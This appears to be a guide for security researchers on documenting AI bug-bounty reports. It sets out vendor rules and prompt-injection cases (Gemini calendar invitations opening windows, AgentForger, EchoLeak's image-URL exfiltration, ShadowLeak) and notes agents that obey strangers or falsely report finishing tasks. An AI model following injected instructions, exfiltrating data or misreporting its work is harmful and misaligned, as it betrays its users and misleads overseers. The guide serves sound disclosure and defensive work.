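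### How vendors have limited reports

Most AI-written bug reports concern ordinary software, but the restrictions they have prompted can also affect researchers who study AI products. In March 2026, volunteers who maintain open-source software described inboxes full of AI-written reports that lacked specific details, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). The Internet Bug Bounty, the fund that had paid curl's rewards, stopped taking new reports because of the influx, SecurityWeek reported. GitHub introduced a tiered bounty that separates verified researchers from everyone else.

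CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) describes Google's concern in March about AI-written reports to its open-source bug bounty. Many contained an invented way to trigger the bug or described bugs with "little security impact". Google first responded by announcing that it would require higher-quality proof, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, its automated testing service for open-source code.

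The higher standard evidently did not reduce the load enough, and in October Google suspended product reports, which affects projects such as the programming language Go. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "the vast majority" of the automated submissions were not valid. Invalid submissions could include both invented bugs and harmless ones, so the statement does not show how many reports failed for lack of impact.

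Google still considers reports submitted before 1 October, and may accept reports of some flaws that affect its cloud products through another bounty program. It has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

In June 2026, Apple capped how many new reports a researcher can have open at once and added a 30-day cool-off period, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. Researchers can ask for a higher limit.

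The cap soon delayed a serious report. Bynario, a security start-up with seven staff, reported eight flaws to Apple in 2025. In 2026 it used ChatGPT to find more than 50 in three weeks, according to TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026), and ran into the cap when it tried to report them. One finding, a chain of flaws that could give an attacker full control of a Mac, was worth up to $200,000 on the black market. Apple contacted Bynario and began reviewing its findings after the *Financial Times* took up the story.

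Good evidence of impact could not help the report while it was outside the queue. A researcher with several findings and a limit on open reports should submit the finding with the worst consequence first and ask early for a higher limit.

Apple also requires a complete report to name the security or privacy mechanism that the researcher bypassed, explain how an attacker might exploit the flaw, and include at least a short, numbered list of steps to reproduce it. To earn the advertised reward, the researcher also needs a working exploit and an account of "the control, data, or privilege you gain by the end of the attack". Apple asks researchers to avoid long AI-written descriptions, and it rejects theoretical issues and AI findings that nobody has properly validated.

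A researcher should include the full impact from the start. Apple allows three weeks to ask for a reassessment of a reward, but it generally ignores information that arrives after it has resolved the issue. The only exception is for researchers who later demonstrate a longer exploit chain.

Apple may stop processing submissions for 180 days from someone who repeatedly sends ineligible reports, and after more than two such pauses it may remove them from the bounty permanently. It will still look at a paused researcher's report if it includes strong evidence, which can be either a captured Target Flag or a complete virtual copy of iOS or macOS that clearly demonstrates the problem. A Target Flag is a marker that Apple places in a protected part of its system so that researchers can prove they got in. Apple's engineers can check either kind of evidence without relying on the researcher's description.

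## Documenting unauthorised actions

An unauthorised action is a change that an AI system makes with a victim's access, when the victim neither asked for the change nor approved it. Google pays for these as "rogue actions", and one of its examples, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, is an injected prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door. To document an unauthorised action, a researcher has to answer three questions:

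- Whose access did the AI system use?
- What had that person asked it to do?
- What changed?

An agent may take orders from someone other than the person whose access it uses. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, file systems and the ability to run commands. Some of the agents obeyed people who were not their owners. A report on such a case should state what the owner had asked for, because the agent did exactly what the stranger requested, and comparing its actions with that request would not show that they were unauthorised.

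Whether the action changed data or settings affects the severity rating. In HackerOne's sample severity table, getting an assistant to modify another user's settings is High, with a $5,000 bounty. Getting it to call restricted internal functions without changing data or settings is Medium, with a $1,500 bounty.

The table applies the three questions to four cases. These can look the same in a chat window because the assistant says it deleted a meeting in each one.

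| Case | Access used | What the user asked for | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack through an invitation | The victim's calendar | A summary of the week | A meeting disappeared |
| Honest mistake | The user's calendar | Deletion of Tuesday's meeting | Thursday's meeting disappeared |
| Approved action | The user's calendar | A summary, then the deletion that the assistant proposed | A meeting disappeared |
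| False claim | None | Deletion of a meeting | Nothing |

An agent's mistake can do as much damage as an attack, but Google's AI bounty excludes alignment issues, and a mistake that no attacker caused will probably count as one. OpenAI's safety bounty covers potentially harmful actions by its agents if the report shows "plausible and material harm". The rule does not mention an attacker, so such a mistake may qualify. A researcher who sees an agent delete the wrong meeting should still test whether a stranger's invitation can cause the error, since that would make it an attack. If the user approved the deletion, the vendor may hold the user responsible, unless the approval screen misdescribed what would happen.

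### Why a chat transcript proves little

Agents sometimes report actions they never took. *Agents of Chaos* describes several cases in which an agent reported that it had completed a task, but the state of the system contradicted the report. In its engineering guidance on testing agents, Anthropic counts a flight as booked only if the reservation exists in the database.

A transcript can also fail to show a real attack. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that answers politely while it sends data out through a tool. Anyone who judged that agent by its replies would conclude it was safe.

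The proof therefore has to come from the system the agent acted on, such as the payment record for the shop's refund. Salesforce recommends asking whether anything else changed that should not have. The transcript is still worth including because it is usually the best evidence of what the user asked for.

### The evidence for an action

Suppose a researcher wants to show that an invitation can make an assistant delete a meeting. They should record the victim account's calendar, with the date and time visible, before sending the invitation, and record the same view after the attack. They should look for new entries as well as missing ones, because checking only the existing meetings would miss any event the attack created. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* describes an attack, found by the security firm Miggo, in which Gemini created a calendar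 event containing summaries of the victim's private meetings.

The next piece of evidence is the tool call, the structured request that a model sends to other software to have an action performed. It names a function, such as deleting an event, and gives arguments, such as which event to delete. The arguments help to distinguish an attack from a mistake. If the invitation named a particular meeting and the tool call contains that meeting's identifier, the assistant is unlikely to have picked it by accident. Many consumer products hide tool calls from users, and a researcher who cannot see them should tell the reviewer.

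A tool call shows only that the model sent a request, which the calendar service may have rejected. The report also needs a record from the service itself, such as an entry in its activity log or a cancellation notice. Because the agent works through the user's account, the log may list the user as the person who deleted the meeting. A continuous screen recording can show that the user did not touch the calendar at the logged time.

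The list of the victim's steps should make clear who or what made each click. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Another browser extension could fake a user's click to start one of the assistant's built-in tasks, which could then read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The assistant treated the fake click as genuine, so the researcher needed to show that no person had made it.

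Manifold rated that flaw high severity by default and critical if the user had turned on the "Act without asking" mode. A report should include the approval mode and whether it is the default. Otherwise a reviewer may repeat the test in a stricter mode, see a warning and conclude that the product works.

If a confirmation screen appeared, the report should include a screenshot showing its full wording. A victim who saw "Delete Thursday's meeting?" had a fair chance to refuse, but one who saw only "Continue?" did not know what they were approving. The researcher can show this by placing the wording beside the tool call that followed. If no screen appeared, the recording should be uncut so the reviewer can see that none did.

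A report of an attack on an agent's memory needs evidence from two stages. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) presents a security test generator that checks separately whether outside content can corrupt the agent's memory and whether the corrupted memory leads to harm during a later task. A researcher can divide a report the same way, with a before-and-after record for each stage. The vendor then has useful evidence even if its reviewers can reproduce only the first stage.

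### Calendar invitations that opened windows

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes the best-documented example of an unauthorised action through a calendar. The researchers sent invitations whose titles contained instructions for Gemini, Google's assistant. The victim asked Gemini about upcoming events, and Gemini read the attacker's title along with the real ones. When the victim later thanked it, Gemini opened the connected windows in the victim's apartment. In other tests it switched on the boiler, turned on the lights or deleted a calendar event.

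The answers to the three questions are clear. Gemini used the victim's access to Google Home, the victim had asked only about their schedule, and the windows opened. The attack also bypassed a limit in Google's design. Gemini hands tasks to separate agents for the calendar, the home and so on, and only a central model is supposed to start them, so the calendar agent should not have been able to trigger the home agent.

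The researchers ran every test on their own accounts, which confined the effects to their own devices and homes. They sent Google a detailed report with videos, so its reviewers could see a window move without relying on Gemini's account of it.

The paper lists 14 attack scenarios, but the team did not run a new demonstration for each. For disinformation planted in Gemini's memory, they relied on an earlier blog post. They argued that the method they had used to steal email subjects could also be used to create a worm, an attack that spreads itself to the victim's contacts. For phishing, they showed Gemini recommending a crowdfunding page and reasoned that the link could instead lead to a fake login page.

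#### How the researchers rated the risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted a risk standard from the car industry. They scored the financial, operational, safety and privacy impact of each scenario, then combined the highest of the four scores with a likelihood score to get the overall risk.

| Outcome | Main reason for the impact score | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Windows opened | Someone could photograph the victim at home, or a burglar could get in | Critical |
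| Boiler or lights switched on | Slight effect on the home | High |
| Calendar event deleted | The victim can easily undo it | Medium |

The likelihood score is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. For most of the scenarios, the attacker needed only standard equipment (3), a graduate's computing skills (2), the victim's email address (2) and less than a day of preparation (3). They could attack at any time (3), and the victim only had to make a common request (2). These scores average 2.5, and a score of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely".

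If the victim had to make an unusual request, the last factor would score 1 and the average would fall to 2.33, which is only "likely". The risk from the windows would then drop from Critical to Very High on the paper's scale. A bug report that is vague about the victim's steps can therefore leave the reviewer unsure of the rating.

Nassi and colleagues called this a "1/2-click" attack because the victim has to do something, but most people check their calendar several times a day. The attack also depends on whether the user's calendar is set to show invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. A report on a similar flaw should say which setting the test account used.

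The rating for the windows rests partly on events that did not happen, since nobody photographed the researchers or broke in. Considering such events is reasonable because a vendor needs to know where an action could lead, but a report should separate them from what actually happened. The reviewer can check that the window opened, but the reporter has to argue that this could lead to a burglary, and that argument is weaker for a window on the tenth floor.

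Nassi and colleagues concluded that 73% of the threats posed a high to critical risk, although their list puts 10 of the 14 (71%) in that range. Google's published reply does not include its own risk ratings.

#### How Google responded

The team reported the flaws on 22 February 2025 and met Google's staff on 6 March. Google asked for 90 days to develop and deploy fixes. It made Gemini require approval for more kinds of sensitive operations, including controlling devices, and improved its detection of suspicious links and injected instructions. Google's staff then repeated the original attacks, with many variations, to check the defences.

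In its reply, which the paper prints in full, Google calls the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them on the live product. Google may have meant that nobody had carried them out against a real victim. It also credits the researchers with helping it to "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack", so it still treated the report as urgent.

The added confirmations did not end the problem. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), from Yair's company SafeBreach, describes getting Gemini to control home devices again after the fixes, in tests where the user said "yes" without knowing what they were approving. SafeBreach reported this in August 2025, and Google confirmed in November that it had mitigated the attacks. A record of the victim's "yes" is therefore incomplete without the question the victim saw or heard.

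As a defence, Nassi and colleagues proposed that an assistant compare what it would do with and without the outside content, and ask the user to confirm if the results differ. A researcher can run the same comparison for a bug report by repeating the victim's exact requests with a harmless invitation in place of the malicious one. If the window stays shut, the reviewer has good reason to believe that the malicious invitation caused it to open in the original test.

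### An agent created by one click

In 2026 OpenAI accepted a report in which the unauthorised action was creating a new agent. Zenity Labs found the flaw in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents and named it AgentForger. Employees build these agents by describing what they want. They normally also review the agent's settings, connect it to services such as Outlook or Slack, decide which actions need approval, and publish it.

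With AgentForger, an employee only had to click an attacker's link to the ChatGPT website. The agent builder then created an agent, attached accounts the employee had already connected, turned off approvals for Outlook and published the agent. Once live in the employee's workspace, the agent checked their inbox every five minutes for new instructions from the attacker. It used the employee's access, but the employee had requested none of these actions.

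The write-up explains particularly well why no confirmations appeared. There was no consent screen because the employee had authorised the accounts during earlier use, and there was no approval prompt when the agent first ran because the builder had just changed the Outlook setting from "Always ask" to "Never ask". Zenity's press release, *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), shortens this to "without a single confirmation". The longer explanation is more useful to a reviewer, who might otherwise suspect that the researchers had switched the prompts off themselves.

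Zenity Labs also listed the conditions for the attack. The victim had to be logged in to ChatGPT, have access to Workspace Agents, and have at least one connected account. These conditions limit who can be attacked, but listing them lets a reviewer set up the right test account at the first attempt.

Zenity Labs reported the flaw on 4 June through OpenAI's programme on the Bugcrowd platform. OpenAI accepted it the next day and fixed it on 8 June. Both the evidence and the kind of flaw may have helped OpenAI act quickly. Part of AgentForger is a familiar web problem, cross-site request forgery, in which a link makes a logged-in user's browser do something the user did not intend. Zenity Labs traced the attack to two faults that engineers can correct: the builder ran instructions from a link without asking, and those instructions could switch off the approvals meant to restrain the agent. Google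 had a harder task with the calendar attack, because its assistant has to read invitations from strangers to be useful.

### How far to test

An agent's actions have real effects even in a test, so the researcher has to limit them beforehand. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters* recommends testing only on accounts that the researcher owns or has the account holder's explicit permission to use. For an invitation attack, neither of the two test accounts should connect to a shared workspace, where an agent could message colleagues or delete their files. If the test involves tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking AI models to outside services, OpenAI also requires the researcher to follow those services' terms.

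The action should be easy to reverse. A researcher can let the agent delete a dummy meeting, send an email to their own second account or switch on a lamp. A payment or a message to a stranger is much harder to take back. If the vendor offers a test environment with dummy data, as HackerOne advises, the researcher should test riskier actions there.

This caution can make the finding seem less serious, since a lamp is less alarming than an open window and Nassi and colleagues rated it lower. The researcher can still convey most of the greater risk without attacking the window. They can demonstrate the attack on the lamp, then show that the victim's account controls the window through the same tool and that the assistant will open it when the user asks. The report should say plainly that they did not test the attack on the window, and offer to do so if the vendor agrees. The vendor may require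 separate approval for windows, in which case the harm is smaller than the researcher supposed.

CERT/CC's template requires researchers to stop once they have established that a vulnerability exists, or as soon as they encounter sensitive data. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, also forbids using a flaw to set up persistent command-line access or move on to other systems. An agent that keeps following instructions from an attacker's emails comes close to the persistent access CISA prohibits. Vendors' own rules take priority over these templates. A researcher who finds something like AgentForger could stop after the new agent performs one harmless task, and ask the vendor before testing what else it can reach.

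Researchers can stop early and still test whether a hijack meets OpenAI's rule that it must work at least half the time. A single attempt can't show this, but they can repeat the same harmless deletion on a test account without extending the attack to new data or systems. If the vendor's policy doesn't make clear whether repeated attempts are acceptable, they should ask first. After recording any agents, schedules and saved memories that the test created, they should remove them.

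## Documenting data leaks

A data leak can leave the victim's account unchanged, so records of the account from before and after the attack may show no difference. The best evidence is usually where the data arrives, such as the stranger's inbox in the calendar attack.

A report on a leak should state whose data it was, how sensitive it was, who received it, and how it reached them. The recipient matters because an assistant that shows an employee their own salary hasn't leaked anything, but the same figure on an attacker's server is evidence of a serious flaw.

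### Four results that look alike

| What the researcher sees | Whose data it is | What would prove a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Another user's data | A stranger's | The text matches a record in the other account, which the recipient had no right to read |
| The user's own data, sent to an attacker | The victim's | The data arrives at a server or account that the attacker controls |
| The product's hidden instructions | The vendor's | Usually nothing, unless they contain something that gives further access |
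| Invented data | Nobody's | Nothing, because the record does not exist |

An attacker usually gets another user's data by asking the product a question and receiving the data in the reply. With indirect prompt injection, the attacker does not need to use the product, because the victim's own assistant opens the files and sends the contents out. A report of this attack stops too early if it ends with a screenshot of a private file in the victim's own chat, because nobody else has the data at that point.

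An assistant can find a file that a user did not expect to see but always had permission to open. If a company has given all its staff access to the salary folder, the fault lies in the company's settings. Under Microsoft's 2026 bounty rules for Microsoft 365 Copilot, flaws that depend on user configuration typically earn nothing. A researcher can check whether the user already had access by opening the file without the assistant.

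The same rules typically deny a bounty for leaking all or part of the system prompt, and Microsoft no longer counts such a leak as a vulnerability. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts model output that reveals proprietary information related to reasoning, and flaws that expose other OpenAI proprietary information, but it does not specify whether a system prompt counts.

Leaks of another user's data are the hardest to distinguish from invented data. A language model can write a convincing customer record, including a name, address and account number, and may respond to an empty prompt with what looks like half of a stranger's conversation. While testing AI coding tools, researchers at hCaptcha, a company that makes tests to tell people from bots, deliberately triggered an error and got back what looked like another user's prompt, including a notebook of code. They noted that with ordinary software,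 the output alone would often have proved a leak. The model, however, could have made it up. OpenAI's security bounty has excluded invented data, including cases in which a model only appears to reveal secrets.

A real person's name and address in a model's output do not prove a data leak, because the model may have learned them from a public web page. Investigating further could break the vendor's rules. Microsoft's testing rules require a researcher who accidentally accesses someone else's data to stop immediately, notify the company, delete the data and acknowledge this in the report.

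The researcher can give the vendor the time of the incident and the conversation ID, a code that identifies the chat. Microsoft asks for this ID in Copilot reports, and its engineers may be able to use it to find out where the text came from. The researcher can also try to reproduce the leak between two accounts of their own.

### Planting marker records

A marker record is an invented record containing a random string that exists nowhere else. The researcher puts it in the test account that represents the victim. If the string then reaches the attacker's account or server, the reviewer can tell that it came from the victim's account.

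For example, the researcher could write a fake invoice with a reference number of 12 random letters and digits. Each character has 36 possible values, so there are 36¹², or about 4.7 × 10¹⁸, possible strings, and a lucky guess would not credibly explain a match. A four-digit PIN is a poor marker, because a model that produced 300 different PINs would have a 3% chance of hitting the right one. An invented project name is also weak, because models are good at guessing what such names sound like. It is best to use a password generator and keep the string fairly short, since a model may miscopy a very long one.

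The rest of the record should resemble the data at risk. A random string on its own proves that data moved, but a fictional employee's salary also shows the reviewer what kind of data an attacker could get. The record should not contain anyone's real details or a working password.

To test the calendar attack, a researcher could take these steps:

1. Put a different marker in each place the assistant can read, such as an email, a stored file and an old chat.
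2. Search for the markers from the attacker's account, try to open the records directly, and save the refusals.
3. Send the malicious invitation, making sure that it contains none of the markers.
4. Make an ordinary request from the victim's account, and save everything that arrives at the attacker's inbox or server, with the times.
5. Replace the markers with new ones and repeat the attack.

Using several markers shows which sources the attack reached. The refusals in the second step show that the attacker did not already have access. A reviewer might otherwise reasonably suspect prior access if both test accounts belong to the same company. Because the invitation does not contain the markers, the model cannot have copied them from the attacker's text. If the new markers arrive in the fifth step, the attacker must be receiving current data, not data left over from an earlier test.

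To prove a leak, the log entry on the attacker's server needs to contain the marker. A visit alone is not enough, because email scanners and link previews open web addresses automatically, so the server may record a visit even if the attack failed. If the marker appeared only in a link that nobody clicked, the report should state this, because a reviewer can still assess a flaw that needs a click.

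Microsoft keeps each organisation's data in a separate area of its cloud, called a tenant. It classifies a flaw as cross-tenant only if an attacker in one tenant can reach any other tenant, not just a pre-defined one. A researcher who moves a marker between two test tenants should therefore show that neither had shared files with the other or accepted an invitation from it. Repeating the attack on a newly created third tenant would strengthen the case.

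### How Microsoft rates leaked data

Microsoft sorts data into four classes. The examples below come from Microsoft's severity classification for online services.

| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Highly Confidential | Customer data, payment data, software tokens |
| Confidential | Confidential source code, business account data |
| General | A postcode not linked to a person, real-time location data |
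| Public | Open-source code, published financial reports |

Microsoft ranks a person's real-time location as less sensitive than their employer's source code, although many people would consider the location more sensitive. Microsoft allows exceptions, so a researcher who can link the location to a particular customer could argue that it is customer data. Microsoft also bases severity on the data an attacker *could* access, so a marker is enough if the report explains which real records the same controls protect.

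Microsoft's classification for AI systems uses these classes to rate information that an attacker extracts or infers through the model itself.

| What the attacker learns | Highly Confidential or Confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another user's input | Important | Low | Low |
| The contents of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A sensitive detail missing from a partly known training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
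| Whether a particular record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| A sensitive fact about the training data as a whole | Moderate | Low | Low |
| The model's design or parameters | Critical | Important | Low |

Microsoft's ratings apply only if an attacker can reach "a sufficient level of confidence or accuracy". Microsoft does not give a number, but a researcher can at least show that the method beats guessing. For example, a researcher might take 100 records, half of which were in a model's training data, and test whether the model's answers reveal which ones. Someone tossing a coin for each record would get 55 or more right about 18% of the time, so a score of 55 proves little, but 95 would be convincing. A method that produces a thousand possible customer records, one of them real, is of little use to an attacker who cannot tell which.

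Microsoft rates the severity of training data theft, but its testing rules list extracting training data without permission as an example of prohibited access. If a product lets customers train a model on their own data, a researcher could stay within the rules by planting markers in their own records and trying to recover the markers from a second test account. The researcher should get permission before trying to extract Microsoft's own training data.

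Microsoft's AI ratings also do not cover leaks from the software around the model. Suppose one user's prompt appears in another user's chat. If the model revealed it, Microsoft would rate the leak Important at most. If missing access controls exposed it, Microsoft would apply its online services classification, which rates exposing another customer's sensitive data in this way as Critical.

The difference also affects payment. In February and March 2026, Microsoft ran a Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty only for participants in a live hacking event. A top-quality report earned $20,000 for a Critical access control flaw but $4,000 for an Important leak through the model. Outside researchers often cannot tell which part of the product failed, but they can record clues. If the stranger's text appears only during a server error, as in hCaptcha's test, the software around the model may well be at fault.

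A report on data stolen through prompt injection should describe how sensitive the data is, because the reviewer has to understand the harm. This applies even though Microsoft's ratings for prompt injection do not mention data classes.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker steal company data by sending one email. The team named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the team's own account.

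To answer a question, Copilot searches the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. It adds the relevant results to the model's context, the text the model uses to write its reply. EchoLeak could leak anything in that context, including earlier messages in the chat, but in any one conversation the attacker could take only what Copilot had already loaded.

#### Why the victim did not have to click

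The attacker's email contained instructions written to look like ordinary business text, which got them past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection. When the victim later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's own documents, followed the instructions, and put sensitive information into the web address of an image in its answer. The victim's browser automatically requested the image, which sent the information out as part of the address. The browser would have blocked a request to an unfamiliar site, but the attack routed it through a Microsoft Teams service that the browser trusted.

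Aim Labs reached this version in stages. The first version required the victim to click a link in Copilot's answer. The team then found a route through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, that needed no click but worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The Teams route required neither a click nor an accepted invitation.

Microsoft can rate a data leak Critical instead of Important if the victim doesn't have to click anything. At one live hacking event, it also doubled the bounty for prompt injection that stole a user's data without interaction. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that hid data from the user's inbox as invisible characters in a link, which the victim had to click. A report on a flaw like that should include the link's full address, since a screenshot would not show the stolen data.

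EchoLeak still required the victim to use Copilot, although Aim Labs called it "zero-click". *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study of the attack, assumes that the victim at least occasionally asks Copilot for something such as a summary of recent emails. Microsoft nevertheless entered "none" for user interaction when it scored the flaw. This suggests that Microsoft does not count an ordinary request as interaction, although its written classification does not settle the point. A researcher reporting the calendar attack could cite EchoLeak as a precedent.

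#### How Aim Labs demonstrated the leak

Copilot searches for text related to the user's question, so the team first had to show that it would retrieve the malicious email. They wrote a long email with sections on common workplace topics, such as staff leave. In their tests, Copilot retrieved it in response to questions on various topics. Ravia does not report how many questions the team tried or how many failed, so the attack's success rate is unknown.

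Reddy and Gujral explain that the attacker's server log would show the leak as a request containing the stolen information. Because that request might come from the victim's network address or from Microsoft's servers, a marker record from the victim's account would identify the victim more reliably than the sender's address.

The victim's screen would have been poor evidence of the leak because it would have shown only what looked like a broken image or link. The attacker's email included an instruction not to mention the email, and Copilot left it out of its sources.

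Ravia claims a "complete compromise of M365 Copilot data integrity", but EchoLeak mainly affected confidentiality. Microsoft rated its effect on confidentiality High and on integrity Low. Calling a data leak an integrity problem in a bug report could lead a reviewer to look for altered files.

#### How Microsoft rated and fixed it

Microsoft rated EchoLeak Critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10, according to the official record reproduced by GCVE (2025). The US National Vulnerability Database lists a score of 7.5, or High, partly because that score is based on the damage spreading less far. Under both ratings, the attacker needs no account and the victim does not have to do anything.

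Microsoft started fixing the flaw in the spring and finished in May, about four months after the report. Customers did not have to install anything, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft and Aim Labs published the details on 11 June, and Microsoft reported that no customers had been affected.

Microsoft reported a similar flaw after EchoLeak was fixed. Its *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published in June, has the same title as the EchoLeak record and describes another flaw that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network.

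#### Leaks that bypass the victim's computer

With EchoLeak, the victim's browser made the first request, so a recording of its network traffic could help confirm the leak. Some agents send data from the vendor's servers instead. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. An email contained hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive information in the user's Gmail and then open a web address containing that information. The agent made the request from OpenAI's servers, so it might not appear in the victim's browser or in the employer's monitoring of the victim's computer.

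A reviewer who checked only those records could wrongly conclude that nothing had leaked. In such cases, the researcher should give the exact time, source address and full contents of each request that reached the attacker's server, so the vendor can look for the same request in its own logs.

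## Documenting policy violations and harmful output

Vendors accept reports of output that breaks their published rules less readily than reports of unauthorised actions or data leaks, because the text is often the only evidence and often only the researcher who asked for it has seen it. A deleted meeting or a leaked invoice, by contrast, leaves a trace outside the chat window. A reviewer can confirm that the model wrote the forbidden text and still find that it crossed no boundary and harmed no one else, and the remedy may be to retrain the model.

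### The dispute over where to report

Google's security bounty program directs jailbreak reports to the feedback buttons in its products. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) quotes Google's explanation that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Anthropic suspects that no vendor can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak. If so, a vendor that paid a bounty for each jailbreak would often be paying for reports of a weakness it already knew about.

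Fixes can also make a product worse for other users. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got past the cybersecurity safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic responded with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding.

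The same episode weakens the argument about retraining, because Anthropic had its fix within three weeks. Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the training programme MATS, and Gleave, who runs the safety non-profit FAR.AI, argue that some methods let a vendor block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. FAR.AI also tested four models under identical conditions and reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. The gap suggests that a vendor's effort matters a great deal. Even the better models are not immune, however, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

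They also tried the alternative channels. Google's thumbs-down button let them label an answer as unsafe but not describe the method behind it, and nobody acknowledged the report. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, takes reports of model problems by email. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a report of a jailbreak that worked across many topics, included redacted screenshots of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The two authors suspect that some vendors stay silent because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue them. This is possible, but they do not show that it explains any particular case.

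Longpre and colleagues favour accepting reports of every kind of flaw and sorting them afterwards. One of their reasons is that the same jailbreak can work on several companies' models. They found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, so a researcher who tells only one vendor may leave the others exposed.

A feedback button is probably enough for reporting a single bad answer. It is a poor way to report a method that produces bad answers to many questions, because the vendor needs to know the method and may have to ask the researcher about it.

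### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026 for problems that may cause harm without meeting its definition of a security vulnerability.

| Area | What OpenAI accepts | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | An attacker's text makes a victim's agent do something harmful or leak data | It works at least half the time |
| Agents | An OpenAI agent does something disallowed on OpenAI's own website | It happens at scale |
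| Agents | An agent takes some other potentially harmful action | The report indicates "plausible and material harm" |
| Proprietary information | A model reveals information related to its reasoning, or a flaw exposes other OpenAI secrets | None stated |
| Accounts and platform | Someone gets round controls on automated use, manipulates trust signals or evades a ban | Access beyond a user's permissions goes to the security bounty |

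OpenAI does not define "plausible" or "material". A sensible reading is that the report should describe a realistic series of events and a loss that someone would care about. Suppose a shopping agent orders ten printers when the user asked for one. The harm is plausible if users normally let the agent buy things without checking, and material if the shop charges for all ten. The report would be much weaker if the agent only put ten printers in a basket that the user had to approve.

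OpenAI treats jailbreaks as out of scope, and its two examples are a model that uses rude language and one that returns information a search engine would easily find. The exclusion covers general content policy bypasses "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", which leaves a little room for jailbreaks that have such an impact. Reporters can also use the case-by-case route for unlisted flaws, but it still requires a direct path to user harm and a discrete remedy.

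Most jailbreaks have no discrete fix, but a researcher is more likely to be able to propose one if the model's safeguards have a specific gap. For example, a product might check typed messages for dangerous requests but not check text inside uploaded pictures. The researcher could then propose running the existing check on that text too, which gives engineers a concrete task.

The proposed remedy can also affect payment. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, OpenAI offers its top reward of $7,500 for reports that recommend clear steps or mitigations for consistently reproducible, high-severity problems. OpenAI keeps discretion over the amount.

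### Bounties for universal jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks through separate programmes that focus on universal ones. The think tank CNAS (2026) calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text gets prohibited answers to many different requests, even in unrelated fields.

| Programme | Subject | Top reward | Who can take part | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty | Biological threats | $35,000 | Accepted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement |
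| OpenAI's Bio Bounty | Biological threats | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Cyberattack help from Claude Fable 5 | None | Anyone | None beyond agreeing when to publish |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives accepted participants a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a model for testing. Anthropic pays more for more detailed and accurate answers from the model, which it grades with an internal rubric.

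OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into a permanent private programme in July and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The programme covers GPT-5.6 and is meant to continue with later models. To succeed in the previous version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a researcher needed one prompt that got answers to all five questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation.

A single jailbreak prompt that works on many questions can earn a larger bounty. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for getting answers to all ten of its questions with one prompt, and $10,000 for doing so with several. Few people manage either. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes an earlier contest with 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams shared $55,000, and only one of them had a fully universal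 jailbreak.

The secrecy rules may matter more to a researcher than the money. Anthropic forbids participants in its biology programme from disclosing even fixed jailbreaks without its consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave could not tell whether participants may warn a second vendor whose model has the same weakness. Brown and Jaycox used the phrase "we buy bugs, not silence" to sum up Google's different approach to the bugs it does pay for.

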